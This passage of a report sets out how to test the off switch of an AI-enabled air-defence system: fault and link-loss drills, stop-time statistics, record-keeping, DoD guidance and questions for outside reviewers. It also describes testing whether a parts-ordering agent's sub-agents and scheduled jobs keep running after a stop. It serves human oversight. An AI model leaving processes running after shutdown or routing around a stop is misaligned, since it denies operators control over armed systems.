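Testers run everything with a disarmed launcher or with interceptors that carry no warhead.

| Test | What the testers do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Component faults | Break one part at a time, then have someone press the switch | The launcher refuses the AI's orders within 1 second, and the screen shows the fault |
| Lost links | Cut a cable or jam the radio at random moments, including the moment of the press | The gate blocks the AI within half a second of losing the enable signal; interceptors follow the silence rule for their setting |
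| Several alarms at once | Simulate thirty drones and a fault that makes one AI decision in five bad | The crew presses the off switch instead of working through the flagged tracks one by one |
| A surprised crew | Start a drill without warning, at any hour | The crew stops the launch during the hold window |
| A stop during an engagement | Press the switch at a random second while interceptors are flying | Every interceptor more than 3 seconds from impact turns away and reaches the empty area |
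| Recovery and restart | After a stop, have the crew fire by hand, then restart | Three operators launch 15 interceptors in 55 seconds; the gate refuses every order from before the stop |

The testers should also break parts two at a time, because the Deepwater Horizon's yellow pod had two faults that seem to have cancelled each other out. If the stop equipment has 20 parts, testing all 190 pairs at two minutes each takes a little over six hours. Some pairs will defeat the switch, such as when one power surge leaves two enable lines stuck live and a relay stuck closed. For those pairs, the testers need to find out whether the first fault sets off an alarm before the second can occur.

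Live flights are expensive. If the base can afford only 30 and none fails, that supports a failure rate below about 10%. The base can run most of the radio trials with an interceptor's receiver mounted on a reusable aircraft, and use the live flights to check that a real interceptor turns as the simulation predicts. CNAS (2025) recommends adapting the Pentagon's test safety policies to uncrewed systems, because their failures pose different risks to human life. Under such a change, the base might be allowed to press the switch at the most difficult moment of a manoeuvre, provided the area below is empty.

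The base already plants one false target in each eight-hour shift, which gives it 299 unannounced trials in 100 days. These trials measure how well the crew notices and judges a bad decision. They do not test the off switch, because the operator normally blocks the single launch instead of shutting the system off. They also never run during a raid.

The planted targets will probably also show that the crew cannot meet the 1% standard. If the crew misses 11% of bad decisions, as the base assumed when it chose two operators, about 33 of 300 planted targets will get past them, for a measured miss rate of 11%, give or take about 3.5 points. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board similarly concluded about blowout preventers that it is hard to expect fewer than one failure in 100 when a person has to start the action. The base therefore claims that the stop works at least 99% of the time once somebody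 presses the switch, and separately reports the crew's measured miss rate without promising that it is below 1%.

### What to record

For every drill, the base records when the decision appeared on the screen, when somebody pressed the switch, and when the launcher or interceptor became harmless. It keeps every stop time, not only the average. Under the assumed distribution of stop times, 299 drills would produce about four stops too late to divert an interceptor. If the base finds ten late stops, its time budget is wrong, even if the average is still 18 seconds.

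Drills in which nobody pressed the switch have no stop time, so an analyst can easily leave them out. Without those 33 of the 300 drills, the remaining 267 could show excellent times even though about one bad decision in nine went through. The base counts the 33 drills as missed stops and reports them beside the stop times.

False stops need the same care with small numbers. A month without one rules out only a rate above about one every ten days. The base records the cause of each false stop, since a loose connector and a confusing display need different repairs.

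The crew's test results also expire when the supplier installs a new version of the AI, because the new version may make mistakes that look different on the screen. The gate's trials still count if nobody has changed the gate.

### What current guidance asks for

Recent Pentagon guidance recognises the need to test people and machines together. The Department of Defense's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls tests of human-machine teaming, calibrated trust (relying on a system about as much as it deserves) and emergent behaviour critical. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the difficulties of testing systems that greatly reduce or remove the role of human operators. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out formal procedures for testing such systems in realistic use.

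The department's 2021 safety guide for uncrewed systems links its advice to the "governable" principle but sets no requirements for how to carry out the tests. A programme could follow the guide and still test its off switch only once, under easy conditions.

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (Eurasia Review, October 2026), an opinion article, comes closer to a usable test. It proposes that defence programmes measure how long it takes to withdraw an AI system's authority across all its processes, without using averages to hide delays beyond a safety deadline. It also proposes that they confirm the result from independent records and reassess the system after any new model, tool or permission. These are one writer's proposals, but a contractor could demonstrate each of them.

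The same approach works for the base's parts-ordering agent. Before a drill, testers start ten harmless sub-agents and scheduled jobs without telling the responders where they are. The responders then stop the agent, and the testers count how many of the ten are still running after an hour, a day and a week. The count shows whether the responders' list of running copies is complete.

### Questions an outsider can ask

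Legislators, journalists and procurement officers can judge an off switch without understanding the AI, if they ask for the right records.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How fast must a stop be, and how often is it slower? | A limit set before testing, and the time of every drill, including those in which nobody pressed |
| What is the system supposed to do after a stop? | A list of its actions with the point of no return for each, and a recording of a stop partway through one |
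| Can anything get past the switch? | The results of trying every known route to the machinery with the stop on |
| Would it still work with one part broken? | Separate test results for each channel, with dates |
| What happens if the link fails? | A trial with the cable cut or the radio jammed |
| May the operators use it without permission? | The log of real stops, and what happened afterwards to the people who ordered them |
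| How many trials has it passed, and in what conditions? | The full list of trials and failures, with the version of the system in each |
| Can people manage without the AI? | The results of a recent drill with the AI off |

If the owner keeps stop times secret for security reasons, outsiders have to rely on someone who can see them. Britain, Norway and Australia require independent assessors to verify offshore safety equipment, but US rules did not when the Deepwater Horizon exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board supports such checks but warns that assessors may feel pressure to approve existing equipment, and that the system can decay into one company paying another to say it is safe. The air base's assessor therefore comes from outside both the unit and the supplier, calls some drills without warning, and reports to an office that is not responsible for keeping the defence running.
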